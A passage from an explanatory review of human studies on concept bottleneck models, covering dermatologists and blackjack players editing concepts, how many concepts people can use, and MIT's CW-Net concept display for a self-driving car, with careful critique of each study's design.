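Dermatology is closer to the medical uses that researchers often propose for CBMs. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. The two possible diagnoses were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The CBM predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and diagnosed seven of the ten images correctly.

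All the doctors saw the concepts and could change them with sliders. Half also saw saliency maps. On average, the doctors were right 78 per cent of the time. Those with saliency maps scored 82 per cent and those without scored 75 per cent, but the difference was not significant.

Seven of the 12 doctors made 93 edits, and only 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. Doctors who edited were about as accurate (78.6 per cent) as those who did not (78.0 per cent). The edits generally brought the concepts closer to the dataset's labels without making the model's diagnoses more accurate. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model and the doctors weighted the concepts differently. If so, a doctor may correct the features another doctor would consider important and still have little effect on the model's diagnosis.

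When the doctors made no edits, they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. The model was right on only 70 per cent of the images, so Furby and colleagues interpret this as over-trust. When the doctors did edit, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 66 per cent of the time. But they may have edited mainly when they already disagreed, so editing did not necessarily make them more critical.

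The overall results imply that the doctors were right on about nine tenths of the cases the model got right and about half of those it got wrong. The model may have misled them, or the images it got wrong may have been difficult for everyone. The study cannot show which explanation is correct, because no doctors worked without help. It also had no group that saw only the label and no group that saw the concepts but could not edit them.

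A second experiment had more of these controls. In it, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack with suggestions from a CBM. The concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. An answer counted as correct if it matched the best move in a strategy guide, so luck with the cards did not affect the score.

There were eight groups of 13 people. Half the groups used a model that suggested the best move for 99 per cent of test hands, and the others used a model with 81 per cent accuracy. The table leaves out the two groups that also saw saliency maps.

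| What the player saw | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable concepts, never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable concepts, edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Showing concepts raised accuracy compared with showing only the suggested move ($p = 0.042$), but the test was one-tailed, which considers only the possibility of an improvement. A two-tailed test would roughly double the $p$-value, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

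Editing had no significant effect. With the less accurate model, people who edited scored almost nine points higher than those who could have edited but did not, while with the accurate model they scored about three points lower. Each figure comes from only part of a group of 13, and people again chose whether to edit. Furby and colleagues also found that people who edited agreed with the model more often, but their accuracy did not improve with the accurate model.

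Each player played one game without the model, with an average accuracy of 74.4 per cent. This was always the first game, so later improvement could come from practice as well as from the model. A hand either contains an ace or does not, but the slider let players enter values in between, which Bogani and colleagues suggest may have been hard to interpret.

People's ratings of the explanations differed little between displays. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, players who used the accurate model rated the explanations 0.78 when they saw concepts and 0.74 when they saw only the suggested move. The doctors' average rating was 0.68, which is typical for this questionnaire.

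### How many concepts a person can use

Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts because longer lists may overwhelm people. They based this choice on *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), for which Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person looked at ten photographs of scenes and marked which concepts on a list were present. The software used these answers to calculate a score for each of four kinds of scene. The person then guessed which kind of scene a classifier had predicted.

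Three groups received 8, 16 and 32 concepts, respectively. A fourth group received no concepts and instead compared the photograph with ten example images for each kind of scene.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct prediction of the classifier's answer | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
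| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The second column gives the percentage of the concepts in each photograph that people found. For the concept groups, the third column gives how often the highest-scoring scene was correct after people had marked the concepts. Guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

People given longer lists missed more concepts and took longer, but were no better at predicting the classifier's answer. Between 8 and 32 concepts, each additional concept added about 1.2 seconds. At that rate, checking all 112 concepts in a standard CUB model would take more than two minutes per photograph. The CBM could still be useful if people checked only a few concepts, but they would need a way to find the important ones.

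The participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how often each correctly explained the classifier's predictions. Most (82 per cent) preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6 per cent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, but the results show no sudden change at that number. Recognition had already fallen by about 11 points between 8 and 16 concepts.

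The study tested a format for explanations rather than a CBM. The classifier was a standard network, and a separate linear model expressed its predictions in terms of concepts. The researchers used only photographs where the two models agreed, so participants never saw an explanation that contradicted the classifier's prediction. No group worked without an explanation or with only a label. The task also measured whether people could predict the classifier's output, not whether they could judge if it was correct.

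### Learning from concept explanations

Concept explanations might also improve people's decisions once the explanations are no longer shown. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) tested explanations of a game-playing system's moves in Connect 4 and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They report that the explanations significantly improved people's performance.

Bogani and colleagues had participants play a game once without help, then with explanations, and then without help again, and measured how much they improved between the two unaided sessions. The experiment therefore tested how well the explanations taught people, whereas a doctor using a CBM would have its help while making the decision. Each condition had only 15 people, and none could edit the concepts. The system was not a CBM, and the game involved a series of moves rather than one classification.

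### A self-driving car that displays its concepts

A study in *Nature* in September 2026 tested whether concepts help people predict what a machine will do. Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional developed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which displays concepts such as "close to cyclist" while a car drives. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how it works:

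1. The car's existing neural network processes data from cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.
2. CW-Net, placed in the middle of the network, turns the internal values into scores for named concepts. It learned to do this from 130 million labelled driving scenes.
3. The last part of the planner uses the concepts to choose the car's path.
4. A screen shows the concepts to the driver as the car moves.

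Like a CBM, CW-Net puts concepts between the input and the decision, but it is closer to a post-hoc CBM because it adds them to an existing planner and learns to imitate that planner's choices. It outputs a path through traffic instead of a label. The experiments tested whether people could learn from reading the concepts, not whether they could correct them. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that driving performance differed by less than 1 per cent from that of leading algorithms. Tomov works at Motional and co-wrote the CW-Net study.

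The researchers first put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. CW-Net showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no such vehicle was there. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.

In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis found that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist but the experimental planner was not set up to use that information. The planner had chosen unsafe paths, and a backup braking system had stopped the car.

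These cases illustrate how a concept display can reveal a mistake that is not apparent from the car's behaviour. They are demonstrations using an experimental planner with known gaps, so they do not measure how often such a display would help. The cyclist case also required further investigation, because a low score alone could mean that CW-Net had failed to recognise the concept.

According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one online experiment included nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another analysed responses from 99 people who passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. Its scenes were recorded on public roads while a person drove the car. People predicted the car's behaviour better with concept explanations, including during surprising events.

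The comparison with speed and steering information is useful because both groups had something extra to look at. But predicting a car's next action from a recording is easier than watching the road and a screen while being ready to brake. The Rundown reports that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. The researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of situations with one type of planner, and it is still unknown whether it prevents crashes.

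CW-Net's explanations also depend on what its concept scores contain. Tomov says the final planning stage acts only on the concepts, so they directly affect the car's path. As in a CBM, leakage is still possible, so the score for "close to cyclist" could also carry other information about the scene.

### From the laboratory to real use

None of these experiments asked people to choose between a CBM and a separately trained standard classifier. In the study by Bogani and colleagues, the label-only group saw the CBM's labels with its concepts hidden, so the labels were equally accurate in every condition. This is a good way to test the display, but in practice a standard classifier may be more accurate than a CBM. If the standard classifier were right on 85 per cent of the items and the CBM on 80 per cent, people who saw only the standard classifier's labels might do better than people who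 could edit the CBM's concepts.

The tasks were also simpler than many real ones. Bogani and colleagues used two classes and six concepts, while a standard CUB model has 200 classes and 112 concepts. With more classes, people may be less sure of their own answers and have more reason to accept help, but they would also have more concepts to check. The researchers removed senders' addresses from the emails, because an address can reveal a fraud without any of the model's concepts. The dermatologists had only one image of each case and no patient histories, while in practice they would normally have more information than the model.

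Half of the emails in the experiment were fraudulent, a far higher share than most people receive. Suppose one email in 100 is fraudulent and a model correctly classifies 92 per cent of each kind. Of 10,000 emails, the model would flag 92 fraudulent ones and 792 legitimate ones, so about nine in ten warnings would be false. People might soon stop checking the concepts behind each warning, and an experiment with ten emails would not detect this.

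Longer use could also improve people's decisions. Doctors often learn later whether a diagnosis was right, so they could discover which of a model's concepts are reliable. But participants in Bogani and colleagues' study never learned whether their answers were correct. In Furby and colleagues' experiments, people generally made fewer edits as they went on, although blackjack players kept correcting concepts the model had got wrong. Participants may have learned when the model needed correcting, or the novelty may have worn off. A study over several months could separate these explanations by recording whether the remaining edits prevented mistakes and how long they took.
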